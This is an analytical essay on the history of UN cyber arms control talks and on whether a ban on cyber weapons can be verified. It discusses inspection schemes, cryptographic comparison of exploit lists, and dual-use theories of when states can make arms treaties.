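By 2010 verification had become a more prominent objection. That year Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, summarised the American case against the treaty Russia wanted, in a passage quoted by Maurer. Americans had argued that a ban on offensive measures could damage defence and would be "impossible to verify or enforce". Nye added that the United States had also resisted agreements that might legitimise censorship.

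In public, American officials relied first on arguments other than verification, most of which would have applied even if inspectors could have checked a ban perfectly. They may still have been concerned about verification in 1999 or 2004. Governments need not give every reason in a reply to the UN, and the pessimism about arms control in Geneva may have rested partly on doubts about inspection.

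### The first expert group

In 2001, Russia proposed a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small UN panel of experts appointed by states. The first GGE began work in 2004 with members from 15 states: Belarus, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Jordan, Malaysia, Mali, Mexico, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group met three times and unanimously elected the Russian diplomat Andrey Krutskikh as chairman.

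Krutskikh was then deputy director of his ministry's department for disarmament and security. The American expert, Michele Markoff of the State Department, coordinated international work on protecting critical infrastructure. Russia had given the subject to a disarmament official, and the United States had given it to an official who worked on defence, which Washington preferred to limits on technology.

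The group failed to agree on a report in 2005. The United Nations attributed this only to "the complexity of the issues involved". Anatoly Streltsov, a member of the Russian delegation quoted by Maurer, said two years later that the main stumbling block was whether existing international law, including humanitarian law, sufficiently covered the hostile use of information technology for political and military purposes.

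In Krutskikh's account, the United States and European countries rejected any reference to disarmament in the report. Russia, China, Brazil and Belarus wanted a new international regime and an unlimited right for each state to ensure its own information security. Krutskikh complained that even with translation the members "spoke different languages" on the essential issues. Both accounts come from the Russian side, but the United States had already declared existing law sufficient in its 2004 reply, which supports them on the main point. Neither man blamed the failure on a dispute about inspections.

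In 2005, Brazil suggested treating crime and terrorism separately from cyberwarfare and the possible need for disarmament. The Russian resolutions had combined these subjects from the beginning, so Western governments could respond to the part about crime and say little about weapons.

### The votes from 2005 to 2010

The General Assembly had adopted Russia's resolution without a vote every year since 1998. On 28 October 2005 the First Committee held its first recorded vote on the resolution. The United States cast the only vote against it, and did so again each year until 2008, although its allies shared many of its doubts about a treaty.

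The United States had little need to vote against the resolution, which did not limit anybody's weapons. The 2005 version provided for another expert group to begin work in 2009. Maurer connects the change in the American position with George W. Bush's second term and a historic low in relations between the United States and the UN. Because Washington had also let similar texts pass for seven years, its votes are poor evidence of what it thought about the details of arms control.

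The opposition also helped Russia present the resolution as more than its own project. Russia had been the only sponsor, but it opened the text to others, and in 2006 China, Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan joined it. By 2008 the resolution had 30 co-sponsors.

In 2007 attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic to knock them offline, and in 2008 others attacked Georgian networks during the country's war with Russia. Officials spoke publicly about Russian involvement in both cases. These attacks could have made an agreement with Russia look more urgent or less credible.

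Barack Obama's administration resumed talks in 2009. That November, a delegation led by General Vladislav Sherstyuk, a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, met officials from the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security in Washington. Two weeks later, in Geneva, the United States agreed to discuss cyberwarfare in the UN's disarmament committee, known as the First Committee. The committee had meanwhile gone back to adopting the Russian resolution without a vote.

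The second expert group, which now included Estonia and Israel, reached consensus in July 2010. Markoff and Krutskikh were the only experts who had also served on the first. The group recommended more discussion of norms for states, measures to build confidence and reduce risk, exchanges of information about national laws and strategies, help for less developed countries, and work on common definitions. It did not recommend limits on capabilities. Russia continued to insist on a treaty, which the United States and like-minded countries still rejected.

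Later that year the United States co-sponsored the Russian resolution for the first time, along with about three dozen other countries. By then the resolution no longer asked governments to define the basic notions of information security. Maurer thinks such definitions might have been a first step towards an arms control treaty. The new text supported further talks, including another expert group in 2012, and committed the United States to very little. Maurer could not yet tell whether the change in the US position was strategic or a tactical part of Obama's "reset" of relations with Russia.

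### Clarke's second thoughts

Richard Clarke, who coordinated cybersecurity at the White House until 2003, wrote in a 2010 book with Robert Knake that the United States was blocking arms control in cyberspace "almost single-handedly". He admitted, "I rejected the Russian proposal". After more than a decade of US refusals, Clarke thought it might be time to review that position and ask whether an international agreement could achieve anything useful.

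Clarke argued that the United States should reconsider because it was more vulnerable than its rivals, so effective limits on what countries did with their knowledge of cyberwar might be in its interest. The Pentagon's lawyers had raised the same possibility in 1999 and left it open. Clarke still did not support the Russian drafts, and was asking for a review rather than a particular treaty.

The book also describes restraint without any agreement. The Clinton and George W. Bush administrations were reluctant to authorise hacking into financial systems, whether to pursue terrorists or to prepare for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Clarke and Knake compare this to a practice in nuclear strategy, in which planners select certain targets but do not intend to strike them, hoping that opponents will follow the same unspoken rule.

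## The argument that a ban on cyber weapons cannot be verified

When Joseph Nye summarised the American case against a cyber treaty in 2010, the objection about verification took up half a sentence. Other writers have spelled out the reasoning behind it, the unverifiability argument, which has four premises:

1. A state will limit a military capability only if it can detect significant cheating by the other parties.
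2. Code has no outward signature. Its owner can copy it, hide it anywhere and rebuild it after destroying it.
3. Inspectors could therefore detect cheating only if they had access to a state's computer networks.
4. Such access would expose the state's own weaknesses and its exploits, so no state will grant it.

If all four are true, states will not make a treaty that limits cyber weapons.

Borghard and Lonergan (2018) give all four premises in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, a short article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Both were research fellows at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. They thought agreements unlikely "if governments cannot detect cheating", and asked how a state could count virtual weapons that nobody can permanently destroy. They argued that because people can write malicious software "just about anywhere", a government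 would have to open all its networks to inspection, and found it "unfathomable" that any would. Verification was one of four obstacles they listed, along with measuring a rival's strength, predicting what new techniques could do, and punishing violations.

Ford had raised a more pessimistic form of the objection in 2010. He compared cyber weapons with biological ones, arguing that states had failed to agree on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention because the relevant technology was so widespread and easy to conceal that even the most intrusive monitoring would not be enough. He expected worse problems with a weapon that "is not even physical". Borghard and Lonergan mainly doubted that a government would let inspectors in, whereas Ford doubted that inspectors would succeed even if it did. If he was right, better protection for the host's secrets would not make a treaty verifiable.

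Earlier writers differed on whether such a ban could be verified. Rathmell (2001), in *Controlling Computer Network Operations*, suspected that controlling spying through computer networks was unrealistic, but thought that states could in theory apply arms control and verification to attacks on those networks. He did not explain how an inspector would tell the two apart, which would be difficult because a spy and a saboteur can break in with the same exploit. According to the literature review in *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023), Denning argued in 2001 that verification would require more interference than most states would accept, and Dunn pointed out in 2005 that a state could keep its code on computers in countries outside the treaty.

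### A cap of 50 exploits

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to store no more than 50 exploits each. They first have to decide what counts as one exploit. Stuxnet used four unpatched Windows flaws in a single program, which might count as one or four. The same flaw can also affect several products. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for comparing states' collections that lists a flaw separately for each platform it affects. By that rule, a flaw in five products would count as five of the 50. Negotiators could probably agree on a counting rule.

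State A then declares that it has exactly 50 exploits and invites B's inspectors to see them. The inspectors find a computer with 50 encrypted files, but they cannot tell whether the files are exploits. A could also have another 30 exploits on a memory stick in a different building. If A began with 70 and deletes 20 while the inspectors watch, it may have copied them beforehand, whereas the Soviet Union could not have kept a copy of a missile it destroyed under the INF Treaty.

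To find out whether the 50 files are real, the inspectors must read the code or watch it break into a test computer. Either way, they will probably learn which flaw it uses. State B can then protect its own computers, or tell the software's maker, whose update will repair the flaw for everybody. Unlike a missile, an exploit may therefore stop working because it was inspected. State B could also say nothing and use the exploit itself. Borghard and Lonergan note that inspection might even violate the agreement it was supposed to enforce, presumably because it would give one state's exploits to another.

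The procedure also rewards cheating. Suppose A has 50 exploits and shows them all, while B secretly has 80 and shows only its weakest 50. After both inspections, B knows about every exploit A has, but A doesn't know about B's best 30. Neutral inspectors might reduce this problem, but they would learn the same secrets, and both states would have to trust them not to pass them on.

Even a correct count of weapons would be a poor measure of either side's strength. Some cyber weapons, such as Stuxnet, work only against one target and require special tools and access. Fifty exploits for an obsolete telephone might be less useful than one for a power grid's control system. Borghard and Lonergan suggest that the skill of a state's hackers may be easier to judge than the size of its arsenal, but they don't see how a treaty could limit skill.

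Cryptography can solve part of the problem. In ExTRUST, each state writes a standard description of every flaw it knows, giving the type of mistake, the product, and the function in the program where it occurs. The states' computers then jointly compare these descriptions while keeping them secret. Each state learns which of the flaws it listed are also known to at least one other participant, but nothing about the others' remaining flaws. The designers assume that a state has less reason to keep a flaw secret once a rival has found it. The exploit may no longer work against that rival, and a public repair would protect the state's own computers. If A and B had ten flaws in common, both might report them to the products' makers and end up with 40 exploits each.

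This would be real disarmament, but it would not enforce the cap. The system hides how many exploits each state has by padding the shorter lists with random entries. The participants do learn the length of the longest list, because they need it to set up the calculation, but a state with 80 exploits could enter only 50.

The designers also found that such a system can easily leak information. In their first version, states put scrambled descriptions into a shared record. A state could have guessed likely descriptions, scrambled them the same way and checked its own copy of the record for matches without the others noticing.

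### How much cheating a state must detect

Whether a ban on cyber weapons can be verified depends largely on what counts as "significant" cheating. The superpowers could tolerate small errors in counting each other's missiles, since one hidden missile among thousands would hardly have changed the outcome of a war. A small error is harder to define for exploits, because one extra exploit might be worthless or might let an attacker into a power station.

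A hidden stock of exploits is probably less dangerous than a hidden stock of nuclear weapons. A nuclear first strike might destroy the victim's ability to hit back. After a cyberattack, a country will usually still have its army, its allies and the option of economic sanctions, and it can spend weeks working out who was responsible. Governments might therefore accept more uncertainty about exploits than about warheads. Malware planted in air defences before a war is an exception, because it could do its damage when the government has the least time to respond.

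States have also accepted imperfect checks in the Chemical Weapons Convention and no inspections in the Biological Weapons Convention. The first premise is therefore false as a general rule about what states will sign, although governments may well insist on better checks for a weapon they value highly.

### The traces that attackers leave

In *Challenges in Monitoring Cyberarms Compliance* (2011), Rowe, Garfinkel and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School and the Air Force Research Institute disputed the idea that code has no outward signature. They thought Johnson's earlier doubts about verification had become less valid because cyber weapons were no longer a "cottage industry". A state now had to find flaws, choose targets, gain access, manage the attack and conceal it, and all this activity would leave traces.

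Some of these traces would be on the developers' computers. An inspector might find tools for disguising code, programs that feed software random input to make it fail, stolen source code for Windows, or detailed maps of another country's networks. Inspectors can often recover deleted files. No single clue would prove much, since ordinary security companies use some of the same tools, but several together might. The paper compares this with UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s, when inspectors found airlocks in a supposed food factory.

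Rowe and colleagues also describe a small test in which they scored 325 Windows drives on how suspicious their file names looked. The drives came from a collection of 1,467 copies of disks and other storage devices from around the world. A file scored higher if, for example, it had a double or very rare extension, or many non-letter characters in its path. The analysis took a few seconds per drive. Several drives stood out, and most of these turned out to be suspicious.

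The test suggests that software could help inspectors decide where to look first. But it is weak evidence that they would find a hidden arsenal. The method relied on odd file names, and a government that knew this could use ordinary ones. The government could also keep the relevant drives out of the building.

Testing might leave a second kind of trace. Cyber weapons are unreliable, and Rowe and colleagues expected states to try them on real targets before relying on them. They suggested that the attacks on Estonia in 2007 were a test for those on Georgia in 2008. Monitors could look for unusual attacks whose victims had a political connection, and set up decoys, such as imitation government websites, to attract them. But researchers at Symantec thought that Stuxnet's makers had probably tested it on a private copy of the plant's equipment, where no monitor on the internet would have seen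 it.

How much inspectors could find depends on the weapon. One expert told Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter that a military chemical weapons programme needs a large infrastructure and may produce thousands of tons of material, while "on the cyber side it could literally be one laptop". A stored exploit can fit on one laptop, but an operation like Stuxnet probably needed a team of developers, stolen design documents and industrial equipment. A cap on exploits would therefore apply to the part of a cyber arsenal that is easiest to hide.

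The claim that nobody can destroy a cyber weapon for good also needs a qualification. Deleting a file leaves its copies intact, but repairing the flaw they exploit disables every copy, including those that inspectors would never have found. The repair protects only computers whose owners install it, and attackers can look for another flaw. Even so, two states could get rid of particular exploits by reporting the flaws, without searching anyone's computers, and no comparable method exists for missiles.

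### Watching from outside

If inspectors cannot enter a state's networks, a rival might check compliance with its own intelligence services, as the superpowers did with satellites. Borghard and Lonergan consider cyber espionage a poor substitute, because a spy must break into a government's computers to see what is on them, while a satellite only takes pictures. A government that discovers the intruder cannot easily tell whether he is checking compliance, stealing other secrets or preparing an attack. If it assumes the worst and retaliates, the attempt to verify the treaty will have caused the kind of crisis that arms control is supposed to prevent.

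Rowe and colleagues propose a less risky method. An international organisation, such as the UN's telecommunications agency, would place passive sensors where traffic enters each country's important networks. The sensors could detect attacks in progress, and perhaps tests. The researchers admit that the sensors would not detect preparations for an attack, because states would hide them too well. The sensors would also miss an unused exploit stored on a disk, because it sends no traffic. Governments might also object to a foreign organisation watching their traffic.

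Reinhold and Reuter address the related problem of recognising a cyber weapon before anyone uses it. They propose assessing measurable features of the software rather than the attacker's purpose or the damage. This could help an inspector decide whether a treaty covers a suspicious program, but the inspector would still have to find the program first.

Reinhold's dissertation, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (2023), also proposes a way for an accused state to show plausibly that it took no part in an attack. Such evidence would concern only that attack, so it could calm a crisis without showing what cyber weapons the state held.

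Outside monitoring might therefore detect attacks and some tests, but the third premise is correct about stored exploits. It may even understate the difficulty, because inspectors with access to government networks would not find exploits stored on a laptop that has never been connected to those networks.

### Letting inspectors in

Rowe and colleagues tried to design inspections that a government could accept. Inspectors would work on site with automatic tools and take nothing away. They would start each computer from a read-only disc containing the search programs, and use devices that block writing to the drives, so that they could not plant a weapon themselves. The host would provide passwords temporarily. It could also reject particular inspectors, declare some areas off limits and restrict the evidence they collected.

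These rules resemble managed access in other treaties, and they would make inspections less dangerous for the host. But the host would still have to give foreign inspectors the passwords to some of its most secret computers and trust the programs on their disc. The concessions also create a problem for the inspectors, because a state that wanted to cheat would presumably put its best exploits in the areas that were off limits.

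Governments sometimes change their minds about inspections. John Maurer's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (The National Interest, 2018) describes how hopeless nuclear verification looked after the Second World War. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control or regulate uranium from the mine to the reactor, because nobody could think of another way to catch cheating. The Soviet Union rejected the intrusive checks, and some observers predicted that nuclear arms control would never succeed.

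The tools improved over the following decades. American aircraft with radiation sensors detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. In 1958, American and Soviet scientists concluded that a network of seismic sensors could alert inspectors to suspicious events, so they wouldn't have to search whole countries. American scientists worried that the sensors would miss small underground explosions, and the 1963 test ban left out underground tests. Digital computers later made the seismic data much more useful. The superpowers agreed in 1974 to exchange geological and testing data, and in 1976 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that provided for American visits to some non-military nuclear sites.

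Satellites also took time to develop. In 1946, engineers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, suggested using them, but early attempts to transmit pictures by television produced only blurs. The CIA then developed satellites that dropped canisters of film by parachute. Maurer stresses that the United States also had to create new organisations to run the satellites and interpret the pictures. ICT4Peace's *How Can Arms Control and Disarmament Contribute to a Secure Cyberspace* (2022) similarly concludes from this history that limited, practical steps led over time to broader agreements.

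The history is a good reason to doubt claims that verification will always be impossible, but it gives less reason to expect a way to verify a ban on exploits. Nuclear explosions shake the ground and release radioactive material, and missile silos are visible from space, so engineers could build better sensors to detect them. A stored exploit has no such physical effect. The test ban also covered only explosions, not stored warheads, so its closest equivalent in computing would be a ban on carrying out certain attacks.

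The Soviet Union could admit inspectors under the INF Treaty and keep its remaining missiles in working order, but a state that revealed its remaining exploits would probably lose them. Soviet concessions on missiles therefore do not show that governments will one day reveal their exploits to each other. The fourth premise is persuasive for any inspection that requires reading the exploits, but less so for methods such as ExTRUST, which a state could use without revealing anything its rivals did not already know.

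### What ten experts said

Reinhold and colleagues tested the arguments in the literature against the opinions of ten experts from Germany, the United States and Switzerland, whom they interviewed in December 2021 and January 2022. The experts included arms control and cybersecurity researchers and people involved in policy. The interviews took place online and followed a prepared list of questions, with room for others. The team then labelled passages in the anonymised transcripts by topic, using 13 labels from the literature and six they added along the way.

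The experts raised political obstacles and the lack of definitions much more often than anything else. More than half mentioned the difficulty of defining a cyber weapon, and some rejected the term. The experts gave political will more weight than the academic literature had. Verification tended to come up later, when the interviewers asked how an arms control measure would work in practice. One expert, who worked in a political institution, complained of always hearing "we can't verify this, so it's not going to do any good".

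The study's topics overlap, so the number of passages under each one cannot show which obstacle is more important, or that verification matters less than scholars have assumed. In one passage listed under political will, an expert explained that governments were afraid their competitors would sign a treaty and cheat. That is the first premise of the argument that a ban cannot be verified. A government that refuses to negotiate because it expects undetected cheating both lacks political will and has a verification problem.

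The questions may also have encouraged pessimism. In the interview guide, a question about the main challenges was followed by one about what the expert would consider "the unsolvable problems" if cyber arms control was generally not possible. Other questions were about whether methods from the Chemical Weapons Convention, including lists of banned items and independent inspections, could work for cyber weapons.

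The study acknowledges several weaknesses. Most of the experts were political scientists, and few had a technical background, which may have led them to repeat mistaken ideas about what technology can do. Some had written literature that the study compared their opinions with. All came from the Global North, and no second researcher checked the labelling. The interviews also took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

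Interviews like these can show which reasons experts find convincing and how they connect them, but they cannot answer the technical question of whether software is verifiable or the historical question of why governments turned down Russia's proposals. Because the group included no Russian or Chinese experts, the interviews also reveal little about what those governments might accept.

The authors concluded that states should prohibit certain actions rather than the technology. Pleil's institute, ESMT Berlin, titled a 2024 press release *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves*.

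### Limits on possession and limits on use

The argument is strong when applied to limits on possession. Nobody has shown how inspectors could confirm that a state has no further exploits, and a government has good reasons to refuse the access that even a partial check would require. Its weak point is the assumption that states never limit what they cannot check. Two governments that wanted a cap badly enough could sign one without verification, but neither would know whether the other was complying.

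Other agreements would require different evidence:

| Agreement | What the parties would need to establish | Where they would look |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on stored exploits | That a state has no more exploits anywhere | Every computer and drive the state could use |
| Reporting flaws that both sides know | That the maker has repaired them | The maker's public updates |
| Ban on testing weapons on foreign networks | Who broke in, and why | The victim's networks |
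| Ban on attacking power grids | Who carried out the attack | The victim's networks |

Under a ban on attacks, the victim holds much of the evidence and usually wants to know who was responsible. Investigators can start with that evidence, without searching the suspect's arsenal. Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter observe that investigators now regularly identify the source of a cyberattack, which many people had considered very hard or even impossible about ten years earlier.

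Rowe and colleagues also propose regulating how states attack. A treaty could require attackers to put a hidden digital signature in their code, which they could reveal afterwards to prove where the code came from. It could also favour attacks whose damage the attacker can undo, such as encrypting the victim's software and later handing over the key. A victim could check both without visiting the attacker. An attacker who wanted anonymity would leave out the signature, so this rule would mostly bind states willing to admit their attacks.

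A ban on use would still be difficult to enforce. As Borghard and Lonergan explain, a state that identified an attacker would have to convince the other parties, some of which could not check the evidence themselves. It might discover the attack long after it happened, when punishment would deter less, and it would have to decide what response was proportionate to damage that was only virtual. Some scholars therefore want an international body to investigate attacks on behalf of all the parties. Their model is the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which shares its data with countries that have few sensors of their own.

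Even Ford thought that a ban on particularly indiscriminate or disruptive techniques might have some symbolic value, because it could establish a norm against them. He also saw possible practical value in an agreement to cooperate on cyber forensics, which would help governments find out who had carried out an attack.

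## Dual use: telling weapons from ordinary technology without exposing secrets

Almost everything that states have limited is dual-use. Avalanche-control teams fire artillery at snowy slopes, banks move cash in armoured vehicles, and the chemical industry makes substances that can also go into weapons. States still capped artillery and armoured vehicles in Europe in 1990 and banned chemical weapons in 1993. People who doubt that states could limit cyber weapons often point out that software is dual-use, but they need to explain why civilian uses would ruin a treaty on code when they did not ruin these earlier agreements.

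In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) divide dual use into two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and it determines how much inspection a treaty needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much inspectors will learn beyond whether a state is complying.

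### Distinguishability and integration

Military and civilian versions of a technology are easy to tell apart if they look different, are made in different ways, or are kept in different kinds of places. It also helps if converting the civilian version to military use takes a long time, because other states then have longer to notice.

Warships are easy to distinguish from merchant ships because they have heavy armour and large guns, and shipyards build them differently. Under naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the great powers limited their warships without inspections and relied on their intelligence services to catch cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes the British Admiralty's view that it would soon hear if another country began building a battleship.

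A uranium enrichment plant is much harder to judge, because the same equipment can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. A country can develop a civilian program a long way before it has to do anything that only makes sense for a weapon. An American official explained in 1967 that governments could often locate nuclear facilities by themselves, but usually needed inspections to tell what went on inside.

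Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and how cheaply people can make more of it. Ships have many uses, so an inspector measuring a battleship in a shipyard might also learn about submarines or commercial designs. Nuclear technology has few uses, and countries usually keep it separate from everything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they raised no concern about secrets outside the nuclear industry.

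A technology can be integrated to different degrees in the military and in civilian industry. Only specialised units handle chemical weapons, so a rival learns little about the rest of an army from inspections. But the civilian chemical industry is enormous, so chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe combine the two properties into four predictions:

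| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a treaty | Warships: states can make a treaty if they check it from outside or restrict inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: states can make a treaty if it covers a narrow activity and they accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons: any adequate inspection reveals too much |

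They call the cell that contains cyber weapons the "dead zone" and expect military AI to end up there too. An inspector would have to look closely at a military computer unit's work to find out whether it was writing defensive software or attack tools. In doing so, the inspector might also see orders, supply records and intelligence carried on the same networks.

### The trade-off in numbers

The condition for a treaty can be written as a formula. Let m be the amount of inspection, d(m) the chance that it reveals a serious violation in time, and c(m) the damage from the other secrets it reveals. Both increase with m. If D is the lowest chance of detection that the parties will accept, and B is the benefit of the treaty to the state under inspection, a deal is possible only if some level of m meets both conditions:

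d(m) ≥ D and c(m) ≤ B

When a technology is easy to distinguish, d(m) is high even with little or no inspection. When it is highly integrated, c(m) climbs quickly.

The next table uses invented numbers to compare an enrichment plant with a military computer network. The comparison assumes that the parties want an 80 percent chance of detection and that the treaty is worth 30 units to the host.

| Days of inspection a month | Plant: chance of detection | Plant: damage | Network: chance of detection | Network: damage |
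|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 6 | 25% | 30 |
| 6 | 80% | 12 | 40% | 60 |
| 14 | 95% | 28 | 80% | 140 |

At the plant, six days of inspection a month give inspectors the required 80 percent chance of catching a violation and do 12 units of damage, well below the treaty's benefit of 30. At the network, the host would accept at most three days, which would give inspectors only a 25 percent chance. Reaching 80 percent would take 14 days and do damage more than four times the treaty's benefit.

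The result depends on the treaty's benefit as well as the technology. If the treaty were worth 150 units to the host, the host could accept 14 days of inspection on its network. The parties could also agree on three days if a 25 percent chance of detection were enough. "Dead zone" is too strong a name, because arms control that is hopeless for a technology at one level of danger might be possible at a higher one.

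Negotiators can also redesign inspections so that they reveal less. In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. American officials later concluded they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories. One Soviet plant posed a particular difficulty because it made both a missile that the treaty would ban and a similar-looking one that it would allow. The Americans developed a sensor for the factory gate that could identify the banned missile without revealing the technical details of the other. In the formula, the sensor reduced c(m) while keeping d(m) high enough.

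Coe and Vaynman add that Soviet leaders came to believe that inspections would embarrass the armed forces without weakening them much, and that their generals were resisting mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

### A model of cheating and spying

The formula above resembles a mathematical model by Coe and Vaynman but is simpler. In their model, one state can arm in secret, and the other tries to prevent this by offering a better settlement of their dispute. In each round, the first state decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to spend an amount k on arming, which succeeds with probability λ. If it spends k, the other state receives a warning with probability τ. Allowing monitoring raises τ, but it can also give the other state an advantage in a war or an arms race.

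When the monitoring state relies only on its own intelligence, the two can make a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

S is what the two states save under a deal by not arming or fighting, and it is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for honesty. A cheater loses this reward if it succeeds in arming, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and the other state finds out. The right side is the gain from cheating. W is what the state can expect once it has the weapons, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ makes future gains and losses count for slightly less than present ones. A higher τ increases only the left side, so there is a minimum level of monitoring at which honesty is the better choice.

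If satellites and spies provide this minimum, the states need no inspections. Otherwise the first state has to allow inspections, and the model then also has an upper limit on access. Above that limit, the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep its promise. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the limit.

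Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections gave away nothing else of military value, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The suspected state could let the inspectors see everything. This is surprising because people usually blame the failure of arms control on cheating alone.

The proof assumes that inspectors with unlimited access are certain to discover cheating, which is doubtful when an exploit can sit on a laptop in a drawer. It also assumes that the monitoring state never gets a false alarm. With dual-use technology, false alarms would probably be common, because a security company's testing tools might look just like a violation.

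### Twenty-four technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 technologies, which they intended to cover every kind of weapon or weapon platform that states have used in the modern era. They explain in an online appendix that they started from existing lists of military technologies and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010.

They left out components, production methods, and technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as semiconductors, electricity and satellite navigation. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone, and no treaty limits them, so including them would have made the theory look more successful, even though states had little reason to limit them anyway.

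The researchers scored each technology high or low on distinguishability and integration. Five had changed so much that they received two entries each, which makes 29 episodes in all. For each one, the researchers studied the treaties and negotiations and graded how well the outcome supported their theory. Their grades add up as follows:

| Type of technology | Episodes | Strong support | Moderate support | Neutral |
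|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard to tell apart, few uses | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Easy to tell apart, many uses | 16 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses (dead zone) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The five dead-zone cases are cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached an agreement on only one of them, biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspections. By contrast, states limited most of the technologies that had many uses but were easy to recognise. They limited eight of these, including machine guns and warships, without any inspections.

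### Long-range missiles

In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could already find the main Soviet launch sites, but analysts struggled to tell what the rockets were for. According to a 1962 US intelligence estimate, the Soviet space programme and the military had "used the same boosters and launching facilities". The United States wanted to inspect both missile sites and space facilities, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

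The two kinds of rocket then became less alike. Space rockets became larger to lift heavier loads, and flew from well-known sites with a lot of support equipment. The military moved its missiles into hardened silos. By 1971 US intelligence could easily tell the two kinds apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT I agreement followed in 1972.

A rival explanation is that satellites improved. Coe and Vaynman give this explanation for the same two negotiations, and Vaynman co-wrote both papers. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 intelligence estimate focused on changes in the rockets. The two explanations are compatible, because monitoring required both satellites good enough to photograph silos and silos that were a reliable sign of missiles.

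SALT I also differed from the 1964 proposals by limiting launchers, which satellites could count, instead of focusing on missiles. The Soviet Union had fewer weapons than the United States in 1964, so a freeze would have kept it behind, but by the 1970s it had roughly caught up. The case is therefore good evidence that similar-looking rockets were an obstacle, but weaker evidence that the freeze would have succeeded without that obstacle.

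### Anti-satellite weapons

In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the superpowers agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit, but did not arrange inspections of what they launched. American officials were confident that they could recognise an orbital weapon. A 1966 report had concluded that it would be "extremely difficult to conceal such a program".

During the 1970s, military and civilian spacecraft began doing similar things in similar orbits. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage the satellite. Satellites were also becoming more useful. Armed forces used them to find targets and navigate, and companies used them for shipping and surveying.

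The United States and the Soviet Union held talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered a civilian vehicle. The Americans promised not to use it as a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to verify that promise. The Americans also suspected that Soviet satellites might conceal weapons. Further efforts failed in 1981–82 and 1987–89.

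The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It said inspections might help but warned that the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk". This matches the theory almost exactly, although a government that simply wanted to keep its options open might have written the same thing. The Carter administration's records are better evidence, because it was officially seeking a ban and its senior officials still concluded in private that verifying one would be extremely difficult.

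Bad relations alone cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons in the same years. Some historians blame the failure on the collapse in relations after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, but the anti-satellite talks had already stalled by then. The two governments had signed the second SALT agreement that June. In 1987 they signed the INF Treaty, with its elaborate inspections, and still made no progress on anti-satellite weapons.

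### Weaknesses in the evidence

Five cases are very few, and two of them, motor vehicles and biological weapons, are doubtful. The other three are cyber weapons, drones and satellites. Vaynman and Volpe list no attempt to limit motor vehicles, yet they count the absence of a treaty as strong support. They graded hypersonic vehicles and early firearms as neutral, although states made no agreements on those either. The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty in the part of the table where treaties should fail. They count it as moderate support because of its problems with verification, but it could equally be evidence that states sometimes ban things they cannot check.

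The predictions for the mixed cells are also hard to refute. The theory gives treaties "modest" prospects when a technology is hard to recognise but has few uses, and both the failed missile freeze and the successful Non-Proliferation Treaty count as strong support for that claim. The theory is better at predicting the kind of verification. It correctly implies that states would accept intrusive inspections of nuclear plants and check warships from a distance.

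The scores involve a good deal of judgement, because the codebook sets no numerical thresholds and coders decide how much weight each feature deserves. For example, air defences are expensive, which counts towards low integration, but Vaynman and Volpe scored them high on integration because armed forces use them so widely. Coders also had to note whether people at the time worried about telling military and civilian versions apart. This risks circular reasoning, since the theory is supposed to explain those worries by the characteristics of the technology.

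Cyber weapons have a single entry for 1969 to 2020, with integration rated as high. That rating is plainly right for 2020 but seems much less accurate for 1969, when computers were rare and expensive.

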